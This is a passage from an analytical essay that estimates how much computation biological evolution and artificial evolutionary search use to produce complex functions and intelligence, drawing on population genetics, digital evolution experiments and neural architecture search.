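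The step from apes to humans is harder to judge. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since our split from chimpanzees, while Erdil argues that there was probably none. The answer depends on when the step first became possible. If it had to start from an ape's brain, it took about 6.5 million years when more than a billion were available. A hard step would happen that quickly only about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is strong evidence against one. But if the step could also have started from monkeys or much earlier animals, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened in one lineage of apes. In that case, the 2 × 10^35 FLOP that the human line has used since the split would greatly understate the compute needed for the step.

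## How much did natural selection learn from each lifetime?

A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, but almost nothing it learns in that time reaches the next generation through genes. A hunter who spends twenty years learning to track antelope passes on the same DNA she would have if she had learned nothing. Her skill changes the gene pool only by changing how many of her children survive to have children.

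Information theory lets us measure how little that is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, two of whom survive. One child in eight survives, and since 8 = 2^3, this selection provides three bits. Yudkowsky argues that this is the gain for the whole gene pool, not for each family. In a population of 10,000, gaining those three bits would require 70,000 children to die early.

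### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957, the population geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes to spread a new gene. A review essay in Inference illustrates this with 10,000 individuals that each have ten offspring, only one of which normally survives. If one individual has a useful mutation, ten of the 100,000 offspring inherit it. The mutation could take over in a single generation only if the other 99,990 died, which would leave a population of ten.

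A slower takeover spares the population but still costs lives. In the simplest case, without sex, the deaths caused by lacking the mutation add up to roughly

*N* ln(1/*p*),

where *N* is the size of the population and *p* is the fraction that had the mutation at the start. For the 10,000 aphids, 100 of which began with the better escape reflex, that is about 46,000 deaths. Weaker selection kills fewer in each generation but takes more generations, so the total hardly changes. Haldane thought that a typical replacement cost about 30 times the population, and that a species could spare about a tenth of its numbers per generation. That allows one replacement every 300 generations.

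In 1961, Motoo Kimura expressed this cost as information. Spreading a gene from a fraction *p* of the population to all of it yields log2(1/*p*) bits, so the aphids gained 6.6 bits in 97 generations, or 0.07 bits per generation. Kimura's maximum was about one bit per generation for a population that doubles and is then cut in half.

### Does sex raise the limit?

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex greatly increases the amount of information natural selection can gain per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this conclusion but explains MacKay's model clearly. In this model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

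Suppose *G* is 10,000 and each position starts out good or bad at random. Individuals then have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, or 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 40. Without sex, the survivors' descendants are near-copies of them, so a few rounds of selection use up the variation and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that a population without sex gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, parents with different good positions produce new combinations, some better than either parent. This restores most of the variation, so the next round gains nearly as much. The gain per generation is of the order of √*G*, and the population can correct its 5,000 bad positions in a few hundred generations instead of thousands.

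Worden objects that the contributions of different genes to fitness are more like factors that multiply than terms that add, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails. He also measures information differently, by how narrowly a species' observable traits are specified. If everyone in one species has blue eyes, and half of another species has brown, the first has one bit more. On this measure, Worden's limit is log2(*n*/2) bits per generation for *n* offspring per couple, or the same three bits for a couple with 16 children.

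But multiplication alone doesn't restore the lower limit. If each good position multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good positions are still the fittest, so the same half dies. Worden's objection is much stronger for parts that are worthless without one another, because selection can't favour any of them until the whole set is present. Both situations occur in nature. Many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, which fits MacKay's model, but that doesn't show that new organs evolve the same way.

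### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not require fitness to be a sum. They define information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolution's outcomes away from what they would be without it. The gain per generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*.

*N* is again the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures, in bits, how unequal fitness is. If half the population dies childless and the rest are equally fit, *C* is 1 bit.

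This limit can be *N* times higher than Kimura's because the earlier calculations left out chance. A new mutation in a population of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of taking over by luck alone. For it to take over in one generation, everyone without it must die childless. A tiny advantage improves its odds only slightly, but requires very little reproductive failure, and selection can favour thousands of genes in this way at the same time. At best, weak selection yields *N* times as many bits for the same amount of reproductive failure.

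Hledík and colleagues give the example of a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with a *C* of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. They doubt that evolution kept up this rate for long, because some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

The table applies three of these limits to a population of 10,000 human ancestors over the 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. Worden suggests a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain alone, as an illustration.

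| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits per lifetime | Bits since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 26,000 |
| Kimura | 1 | 0.0001 | 260,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues, with *C* = 0.03 | 600 | 0.06 | 1.6 × 10^8 |

These limits define information differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but all of them allow far less than one bit per lifetime. Even if half of each generation died childless, the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved would be two bits per generation. A population of 10,000 performed about 2 × 10^33 FLOP of neural computation over this period, so each bit took at least 10^25 FLOP by the most generous limit in the table and nearly 10^28 by Kimura's.

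Worden uses his limit of a tenth of a bit per generation to argue that human brains contain very little new design. Over about 100 million generations of animal evolution, that limit allows 10 million bits, his rough ceiling for the design of any animal brain. Human brains grew rapidly only in the last two million years. He counts that as 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. Generations of 25 years would give 80,000, but that would still allow only 8,000 bits. This fits the anatomical evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The calculation isn't independent proof, however, because a limit of 600 bits per generation would allow 48 million bits in the same period.

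### How much design fits in a genome?

Each of the human genome's three billion letters can store up to two bits, so the whole genome can store at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that less than 15 per cent of the genome is under detectable selection, or at most about 110 megabytes. Even that part probably holds less than two bits per letter, because different sequences can often do the same job. But selection too weak to detect could have stored a lot of information across the rest of the genome.

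Yudkowsky argued for a much lower limit. As *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains, mutations damage about one letter in 10^8 per generation. If selection can repair only about one bit of damage per generation, it can maintain about 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes. An addendum to Yudkowsky's post reports that simulations with sexual reproduction did not match this limit. In one, the information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

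A formula from Hledík and colleagues accounts for that result. With sex and weak selection, a population can maintain about

*N* / (*μ*(1 + 4*Nμ*))

bits per unit of *C*, where *μ* is the mutation rate. When *Nμ* is large, this becomes 1/(4*μ*²), the inverse square. For 10,000 people and a mutation rate of 10^−8, it gives about 10^12 bits, far more than the genome can hold. So mutation probably doesn't impose the 25-megabyte ceiling, though strong selection and interactions between genes would reduce the amount.

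Even the full human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of each of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The 7,500 synapses of the worm *C. elegans* would need only about 62,000 bits, a tiny part of its genome. The human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain and for learning instead, and experience supplies much of the rest.

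Theory also gives a reason to expect evolution to favour general abilities. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines proposals that the mind copes with hard decisions by using suitable shortcuts that evolution gave it. In three of these proposals, finding the right shortcuts is itself too hard for evolution to do reliably with reasonable resources. Selecting for general-purpose problem-solving is feasible because the brain then does the hard work.

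Cotra based one of her alternative estimates on the genome's size. She supposed that a transformative model would need one adjustable number for each of the genome's 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and would learn from episodes lasting about five years each. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. With that much compute, the model would train on two or three episodes per byte, so it would have to learn several bits from each episode, far more than selection got from a human lifetime. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. The neural networks of 2020 performed between 1 and 100 operations per adjustable number at each step, whereas a design as compact as the genome would have to perform millions.

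### Where did the lifetimes go?

Shulman and Bostrom and Cotra list several ways in which natural selection was an inefficient method of producing intelligence:

- **Selection for other traits.** Many animals die of infection, cold or bad luck, and their deaths say little about their brains. Intelligence also has costs, such as a greater need for food and a longer childhood, so selection often works against it.
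- **Noisy results.** Suppose a mutation raises an animal's chance of surviving from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Distinguishing that from chance, at two standard errors, takes about 80,000 animals with the mutation and 80,000 without it. A direct test of the ability could need far fewer.
- **Populations larger than necessary.** The number of animals depends on how many the environment can feed, not on how many the search needs. In MacKay's model, once a population is large enough to maintain its variation, making it 100 times larger multiplies the cost by 100 and adds almost nothing to the gain per generation.
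- **Repeated failures.** Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Natural selection also can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, so it has to test each one separately.
- **Getting stuck.** When a population is stuck on a low peak, an engineer could increase the variation for a while, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

Large populations are partly useful because they produce rare mutations sooner. The other compute savings are hard to add up because they overlap. For example, a less noisy test of fitness also reduces the number of animals needed.

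Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total saving, but the largest saving in their range, 25 orders of magnitude, can't apply to every estimate of evolution's compute. It would cut Cotra's total to the equivalent of ten seconds of activity in one human brain, too little to test even one candidate properly. A saving that large makes sense only for totals that include detailed simulation of neurons. It would cut Shulman and Bostrom's highest compute estimate, 3 × 10^51 after correction, to 3 × 10^26.

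A reduction of ten orders of magnitude is easier to imagine. If Worden is right that a brain's design takes at most 10 million bits, and a search could gain one bit from each full human lifetime of 10^24 FLOP, finding the whole design would take at most 10^31 FLOP. But this assumes the search can always find the next bit by testing a reasonable number of candidates, and whether it can depends on the fitness landscape.

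### Waste or difficulty?

If most of evolution's computation was wasted, a more efficient search could avoid that waste, but it would still need much of the computation if good designs were hard to reach by any method. Mathematicians have proved results that seem to support each view, because the results assume different fitness landscapes.

In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) compare evolution to guessing a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*. Guessing the whole word afresh each time takes *K*^*L* rounds on average. Keeping every correct letter and guessing only the others again takes about *K* ln *L* rounds. For 20,000 genes and a one in 40 chance of improving each gene per round, the first method takes about 10^32,000 rounds (they print 10^34,040) and the second about 390, or 414 by their more exact formula.

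The one in 40 is meant to represent a year of mutations in a population with a million births, so the example replaces 20,000 genes in about four centuries. Real evolution is far slower, because a useful mutation takes many generations to spread and most disappear by chance while they are rare. The calculation answers the claim that evolution had to guess everything at once, but it doesn't estimate how long evolution takes. It also assumes that each correct letter is useful immediately, whatever the other letters are.

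Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their basic model, a sequence has no value until it is within a certain distance of a target. Two random DNA sequences differ at about three quarters of their positions, since there are four letters. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that unless the target region extends to about that distance, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. This holds even if the search starts a few steps away, because nearly every random change leads away from the target. Running more independent searches does not solve the problem, and sex shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

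They also found a way for evolution to avoid searching every possible sequence. If gene duplication keeps producing fresh copies that are only a few mutations from the target, most copies will mutate away from it, but one will soon reach it. For example, a gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes. If two of its letters are wrong, two random changes in a row will fix both about once in 4.5 million attempts. Searching all sequences of that length would take about 10^602 attempts.

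The biologist Claus Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, writes that the paper "uses lots of math to say little of consequence" and compares its ideas to old creationist arguments. The criticism is fair if anyone takes the flat landscape to describe how most genes evolved. But the result shows how much evolution gains from starting with something that nearly works, as it did when duplicated genes contributed to the growth of the human cortex.

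In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities can evolve with reasonable resources. He treated evolution as a kind of learning in which the learner sees only how well each variant performs overall. Rules such as "respond when all of these signals are present" can evolve this way, at least when each signal is present half the time, independently of the others. A rule such as "respond when an odd number of the signals in this set are present" can't. With 100 signals there are about 10^30 possible sets, and every wrong set gives the right response exactly half the time, so a variant's score doesn't show whether it is close to the right set. A learner that saw the individual cases could find the set with simple algebra from a little over 100 of them. The difficulty in a problem like this comes from reducing a lifetime of experience to a score, and a method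 that uses the details can avoid it.

Other landscapes are hard even for a searcher that has more information. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) studies a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on a few other genes. It proves that two others are enough to create landscapes where every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. A population that starts at one of these points never gets stuck on the way up, but it can't reach a peak in any feasible time. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a mountain that has become a maze. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) explains that no efficient algorithm of any kind can find a peak on every such landscape, unless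 a widely held but unproved assumption about computation is false.

These results are about reaching a peak on the worst landscapes, and human intelligence need not be a peak. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, points out that on a hard landscape a population can keep improving indefinitely, even if its environment never changes. Evolution could therefore have produced intelligent animals long before finding the best design available to it. He suggests possible examples of hard landscapes, from single genes to animals that learn, but says it is an open question how common they are in nature.

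Octopuses, crows and apes became clever through separate evolution, which suggests that animals like these were not very hard to evolve once worms had nervous systems. Much of the computation evolution used after that point was therefore probably unnecessary. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of the first nervous systems. Researchers can test how much the evolution of complex functions in general depends on useful intermediate steps by evolving computer programs with and without rewards for those steps.

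## What does it cost to evolve a complex function in a computer?

Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Biologists use it because they can trace every ancestor of a program and rerun the same history under different rules. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how a complicated function evolves. Their runs worked like this:

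1. A run starts with 3,600 identical programs on a grid. Each is a loop of 50 instructions, drawn from a set of 26. Fifteen of the instructions make the program copy itself, and the other 35 do nothing.
2. Copying is imperfect. Each instruction has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another, and each copy has a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. A copy of the ancestor has 0.225 mutations on average.
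3. The new copy overwrites a neighbouring program or its own parent, so programs that copy themselves faster spread.
4. A program gets processor time in proportion to its length, multiplied by rewards for any logic operations it performs on strings of 32 binary digits.

The only logic instruction is "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A program has to build every other operation from nands and instructions that move data. The two simplest of the nine rewarded operations each double a program's processor time. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions where two strings have the same digit. It needs at least five nands and multiplies processor time by 32. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine runs 2^25, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

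### With and without rewards for simpler operations

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 runs. In another 50 runs, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. Yet these runs tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes (distinct programs), compared with 12.2 million in the first 50. Their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

No particular simpler operation was essential. The researchers tried 36 other reward schemes, each leaving one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded, with ten runs per scheme. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme and in 124 of the 360 runs, or 34 per cent. It evolved in 46 per cent of runs when they rewarded every operation, but the difference could be due to chance.

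Simpler operations helped because evolution reused their parts. In one population the researchers examined closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and simpler operations also used 22 of those 35. The program differed by only one mutation from its parent, which could not perform EQU.

In that population, the line of descent leading to EQU included 111 steps at which a program differed from its parent, separated by many generations of exact copies. Fitness rose at 45 of these steps, stayed the same at 48 and fell at 18. The last change before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its fitness. Only two programs ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful runs, the first program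 to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before. A search that rejected every harmful change would have missed those three routes, though it might have found others.

### What a run cost

Each run lasted 100,000 updates, and a program executed 30 instructions per update on average. The cost was therefore

100,000 × 30 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^10 instructions.

Counting the failed runs, each success took about 2.3 × 10^10 instructions. An Avida instruction is not a FLOP, and a computer performs many operations to carry one out. Even at 1,000 operations per instruction, a run would take only about 10^13 operations. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain does that much in a hundredth of a second.

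By this measure, evolution used less computation than a programmer. Lenski and colleagues also wrote an EQU program by hand in 19 instructions, which is probably the fewest possible. If the job took an hour, the programmer's brain performed 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, over 300,000 times as many operations as the run. Blind search could run millions of tests because each one took so little computation. The ancestor needed only 189 instructions to produce a copy. Understanding reduces the number of tests, so it saves much more computation when each test requires a lot.

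The number of possible programs of the ancestor's length, 26^50 or about 5.6 × 10^70, is a poor measure of how hard EQU was to find, because nobody knows how many of them perform it. The handwritten program, which has 19 instructions, is a better guide. There are about 8 × 10^26 possible programs of that length, and evolution tested about 2.7 × 10^7 genotypes per success. Even if ten billion of those programs performed EQU, guessing programs of that length at random would take about three billion times as many tests as evolution did.

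None of the 50 runs that rewarded only EQU evolved it, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 6 per cent. The experiment therefore shows only that evolving EQU took at least about eight times as much compute without the other rewards. The comparison with guessing suggests that the real factor could be enormously larger.

### Self-copying programs from random code

People wrote Avida's first self-copying program, so the compute used to evolve EQU doesn't include the compute needed to find one. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random code instead. Most of their experiments used BFF, a version of the tiny programming language Brainfuck in which programs can overwrite themselves and each other. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. In each round, they joined strings in random pairs, ran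 each pair as one program for up to 8,192 steps, then split it and returned the halves to the soup. Although they didn't reward any behaviour, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of runs.

If every string joins one pair per round, a full run takes at most 9 × 10^12 steps. The real number is lower because many programs stop early. In another version, which used the language Forth and one long tape of code, the researchers directly estimated the computation required. Effective self-copiers usually appeared after about 1.8 × 10^11 instructions, or a minute of computing.

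Whether self-copying programs appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In one form of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and almost all runs produced self-copying programs within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. Handwritten ones did spread when the researchers added them, but the shortest anyone managed to write was 60 bytes long. A modified SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte version but still produced none by itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this minimum length is a critical factor, though probably not the only one.

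They also argued that self-copiers arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starts or random mutation. Members of the same Google team have since revised that view. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears, before it takes over. In the soup, they tested an average of 5 million programs before finding one. Drawing strings at random took 29 million, only about six times as many.

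Few of the 256 possible bytes are BFF instructions, so they then changed the odds of the random draws to make half of them instructions. They also added one other byte that helps a program find where to copy to. These changes reduced the average to 94,000 tests, about a fiftieth of the soup's number (they put the factor at 25). Self-copiers still needed interaction between programs to spread, but interaction was not an especially powerful way to find them.

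About one random BFF string in 29 million can copy itself, although there are about 10^154 possible strings. A search can therefore take little compute even in a huge space if solutions are common enough. Selection could not help find the first self-copying string, because selection requires something that already copies itself. Using a little human knowledge to change the odds made random draws 300 times as efficient.

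### Bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate

In 1988, Lenski's laboratory started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same clone. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows back 100-fold in about 6.6 generations. The bacteria live on glucose, but the liquid also contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, and *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present.

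*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how one population began to use citrate. Weak citrate users appeared by generation 31,500. Stronger ones took over around generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. At about 5 × 10^8 new cells a day, the population had produced roughly 2 × 10^12 cells by generation 31,500, and all twelve populations together had produced about 3 × 10^13. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years no other population had evolved this ability.

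Blount and two co-authors tested in 2008 whether the delay was simply a wait for one very rare mutation. If so, bacteria from any point in the population's history should have had the same chance of evolving citrate use. The laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so the researchers could revive them and try again:

| Replay experiment | Scale | New citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 populations | 4 |
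| Spread cells on plates with citrate as the food | 340 plates | 5 |
| The same on a larger scale | 2,800 cultures, about 4 × 10^13 cells | 8 |

All 17 citrate users came from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later, 13 of them from generation 30,500 or later. The third experiment was inconclusive by itself, but the combined results would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original strain. Some earlier mutation had made the change more likely, but it still occurred at a rate of only about 7 × 10^−13 per cell per generation, roughly a thousandth of the usual rate for a change to a single DNA letter.

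The last step reused a gene that *E. coli* already had, for a protein that brings in citrate. The gene was inactive when oxygen was present, but a duplication put a copy under the control of a DNA switch that works in oxygen. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the population had earlier adapted to feed on acetate released by other cells. This seems to have changed its metabolism in a way that made taking in citrate slightly useful, when before it had been harmful. The preparatory changes therefore spread for reasons unrelated to citrate.

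The delay also depended on the conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question what the delay shows about the role of history. Their group had earlier obtained citrate users within about 100 generations by selecting directly for growth on citrate. In Lenski's flasks, a weak citrate user also had to compete with bacteria that were getting better at using glucose. Citrate use therefore took 3 × 10^13 cells to evolve under one set of conditions, and a search aimed at it can take far fewer.

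### What carries over to brains?

| Function | Tests per success | What helped along the way |
|---|---|---|
| EQU, with simpler operations rewarded | 2.7 × 10^7 genotypes | Rewards chosen by the designers |
| EQU, with nothing else rewarded | Probably over 3 × 10^8 genotypes | Nothing |
| First self-copying BFF program | 5 × 10^6 programs | Nothing, but solutions were common |
| Citrate use in Lenski's populations | 3 × 10^13 cells | Adaptations to other food |

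Citrate use took about a million times as many tests to evolve as EQU, although it mainly required switching on an existing gene. Part of the difference is that most bacteria are exact copies of their parents. At the usual mutation rate, only about one cell in 400 has a new mutation. That still leaves roughly 7 × 10^10 mutants, more than 2,000 times the number of genotypes tested for EQU. The apparent complexity of a function is therefore a poor guide to how many tests it takes to evolve.

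Testing a brain would take far more compute than testing a logic function. If each test took a human lifetime's 10^24 FLOP, even EQU's 2.7 × 10^7 tests would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Evolving a brain would also take more tests, because a brain is much more complex. Specifying 19 instructions from a set of 26 takes 89 bits, whereas Worden's upper limit for the design of an animal brain is 10 million bits. If the number of tests grew in proportion to the number of bits, the total would be 3 × 10^36 FLOP, well below Cotra's 10^41.

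That figure is only an illustration, since Worden's ceiling is disputed and a good test might not need a whole lifetime. The most important assumption is Moravec's rule that effort grows linearly with the number of stages. The rule fails if the search reaches a point where no small change is useful.

In Avida, the designers knew the target and made sure there were useful stages on the way to it by rewarding simpler operations that could contribute. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that this "stacked the deck", and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a good answer to people who doubt that complex organs can evolve. But a count of the compute used to evolve EQU leaves out the human work of choosing what to reward. In nature, sharper eyes and better memories could be useful to animals long before anything could reason. Someone evolving a mind in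 a computer would have to provide a world, or a set of tests, in which similar steps were useful.

Choosing those steps is hard even for simple arithmetic. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs for the Z80, an old processor that has no multiplication instruction. Programs had to evolve the ability to copy themselves, and those that correctly calculated a polynomial, such as a square or a cube, got more chances to copy. A run took at most about 10^15 instructions.

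When the researchers gave every program the same polynomial, the population solved only the simplest polynomials. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. The population did much better when the researchers divided it into 32 groups, gave each group a different polynomial, and occasionally let programs from different groups interact. Solutions to easier problems could then spread and become starting points for solving harder ones.

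Cicala and colleagues also gave the whole population a series of problems, one after another. Ordering the problems from easy to hard worked markedly worse on squares and cubes than following a route by which solutions had spread between the groups in earlier runs. The researchers needed those earlier runs to find the better order.

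## What has evolutionary search over neural networks cost and found?

Neural architecture search is automated search over neural network designs. A design, or architecture, specifies how many layers a network has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. Gradient descent then sets the network's weights during training. In the evolutionary version, mutation and selection choose the architecture before training, much as genes lay out a brain that then learns from experience.

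Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used this procedure:

1. Write each design as a short list of choices, which serves as its genome.
2. Train 100 random designs briefly on labelled pictures, and measure how accurately each one labels pictures it was not trained on.
3. Pick 25 of the 100 at random and copy the most accurate.
4. Change one choice in the copy at random, such as the operation that one part performs.
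5. Train the copy, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
6. Discard the oldest design and return to step 3, until 20,000 designs have had their turn.

Nearly all the compute goes to training. One search kept 450 graphics chips busy for about a week, which is about 75,600 chip-hours, or 3.8 for each of its 20,000 designs. Making a new design by copying a list and changing one entry takes a tiny fraction of a second. Even if it took a full second, 20,000 copies would need less than 6 hours.

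### From one layer to AmoebaNet

An earlier Google team had started from almost nothing. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, began with 1,000 single-layer networks that were very bad at the task, labelling small pictures from a collection called CIFAR-10. Mutations could add or remove layers and connections, or change their settings. They calculated the cost of each run as

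total = Σ (*F*_t *N*_t + *F*_v *N*_v),

summed over all the candidates. *F*_t is the FLOP needed to train a candidate on one batch of pictures and *N*_t is the number of batches. *F*_v and *N*_v are the same quantities for measuring its accuracy. Each candidate trained on 25,600 batches of 50 pictures, whereas the 5,000 pictures held back for measuring its accuracy would fill only 100 such batches.

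A run took about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which is what a human brain performs in 25 hours at Cotra's rate. Five runs reached an average accuracy of 94.1 per cent, and the best network reached 94.6 per cent. Hand-designed networks had scored between 90.7 and 96.7 per cent, so evolution had matched respectable human designs but not the best ones.

When the researchers turned selection off, accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent. This drop exaggerates the benefit of selection, because the run without it used only 2 × 10^17 FLOP in the same time on the same hardware. That run mostly produced small networks that trained quickly.

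These networks could inherit their parents' trained weights wherever the layers still matched, whereas animals do not genetically inherit what their parents learned. Without that inheritance, a run with the same compute reached only 92.2 per cent. The researchers also freed a population stuck at a poor local optimum by temporarily raising the mutation rate, as Shulman and Bostrom had suggested an engineer could.

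The 2018 search replaced the nearly empty starting point with a frame that people had designed, in which two small modules repeat many times. Evolution only had to fill in the modules. Each module combines earlier results in five steps, choosing from eight operations, which leaves about 3 × 10^29 ways to fill in the pair (many of them equivalent). The winner, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved network to beat human designs on ImageNet, a much harder collection of pictures. It scored 82.8 per cent, compared with 81.5 for the best human design listed.

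Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same code and hardware. In the reinforcement learning runs, a second neural network proposed designs and was rewarded for accurate ones. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and ended with about the same accuracy, and its designs took less compute to run. Both methods beat random search. The 15 searches took a week each, for a total of about 47,000 chip-days.

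On ImageNet, AmoebaNet-A was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the design that reinforcement learning had earlier found in the same search space. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A more than fivefold added another 1.1 points. The search space and the size of the network therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice between these two search methods.

Discarding the oldest design instead of the worst helped reduce the effect of noise in the scores. A design can score well once by luck, and if it stays in the population it can leave many descendants. When every design is soon discarded, a design can persist only through copies that keep scoring well after retraining.

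### The Evolved Transformer and its carbon bill

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied evolutionary search to translation. The search started from the Transformer, a design published in 2017 that later became the basis of large language models. The search space held about 7 × 10^115 designs.

The researchers saved compute by giving each candidate a short training run and continuing only with those that scored above a threshold. The main search tested 15,000 candidates, and more than 13,000 of them failed at the first threshold. The search took 979 million training steps, compared with 3.6 billion if every candidate had been trained in full.

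The Evolved Transformer translated better than the large Transformer with 45 per cent fewer operations. Its advantage over a Transformer of equal size was clearest in small networks and shrank as the networks grew.

A smaller experiment shows how much the search depended on its starting point. The researchers ran the same search three times from the Transformer and three times from random designs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probability. The Transformer, a human design, scored 4.75. With 6,000 candidates, searches that started from the Transformer improved this to 4.50 on average, but searches that started from random designs reached only 5.23, which is worse than the human design.

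The search became famous for its supposed cost. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that running it on ordinary graphics chips would cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million and emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, fuel included.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had access to the records, and some of them had worked on the search. It used 200 of Google's own chips for 6.8 days, performed 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. They attribute most of the gap to the estimate's assumption that the search trained full-size models, when it trained small ones and enlarged only the winners. This assumption made the energy figure 18.7 times too high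 even for an average organisation. They attribute the remaining factor of nearly five to Google's more efficient chips and data centres.

The arithmetic shows the first error. The large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight graphics chips. Scaling that to 979 million steps gives 274,120 hours, exactly the figure Strubell and colleagues used. But they also estimated the time on Google's chips from the smaller model's speed and got 32,623 chip-hours, which they priced at only $44,000 to $147,000. That time almost exactly matches the true figure. The dispute was therefore about the graphics-chip estimate, the one that attracted attention.

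Such a search saves compute overall only if people use the result enough. Training a medium Evolved Transformer took about 6 × 10^18 fewer FLOP than training a large Transformer of similar quality, so about 500 such training runs would save as much compute as the search used. A single large model can also save that much. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the evolved design for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted.

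### How good is random search?

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether elaborate search methods find much better designs than random search. Li and Talwalkar drew designs at random, trained them all briefly and gave more training only to the promising ones. On CIFAR-10, random search misclassified 2.85 per cent of pictures, compared with a published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading method. On a word-prediction test, perplexity was 56.4 for random search and 56.3 for ENAS. Another leading method, DARTS, still did better than this form of random search.

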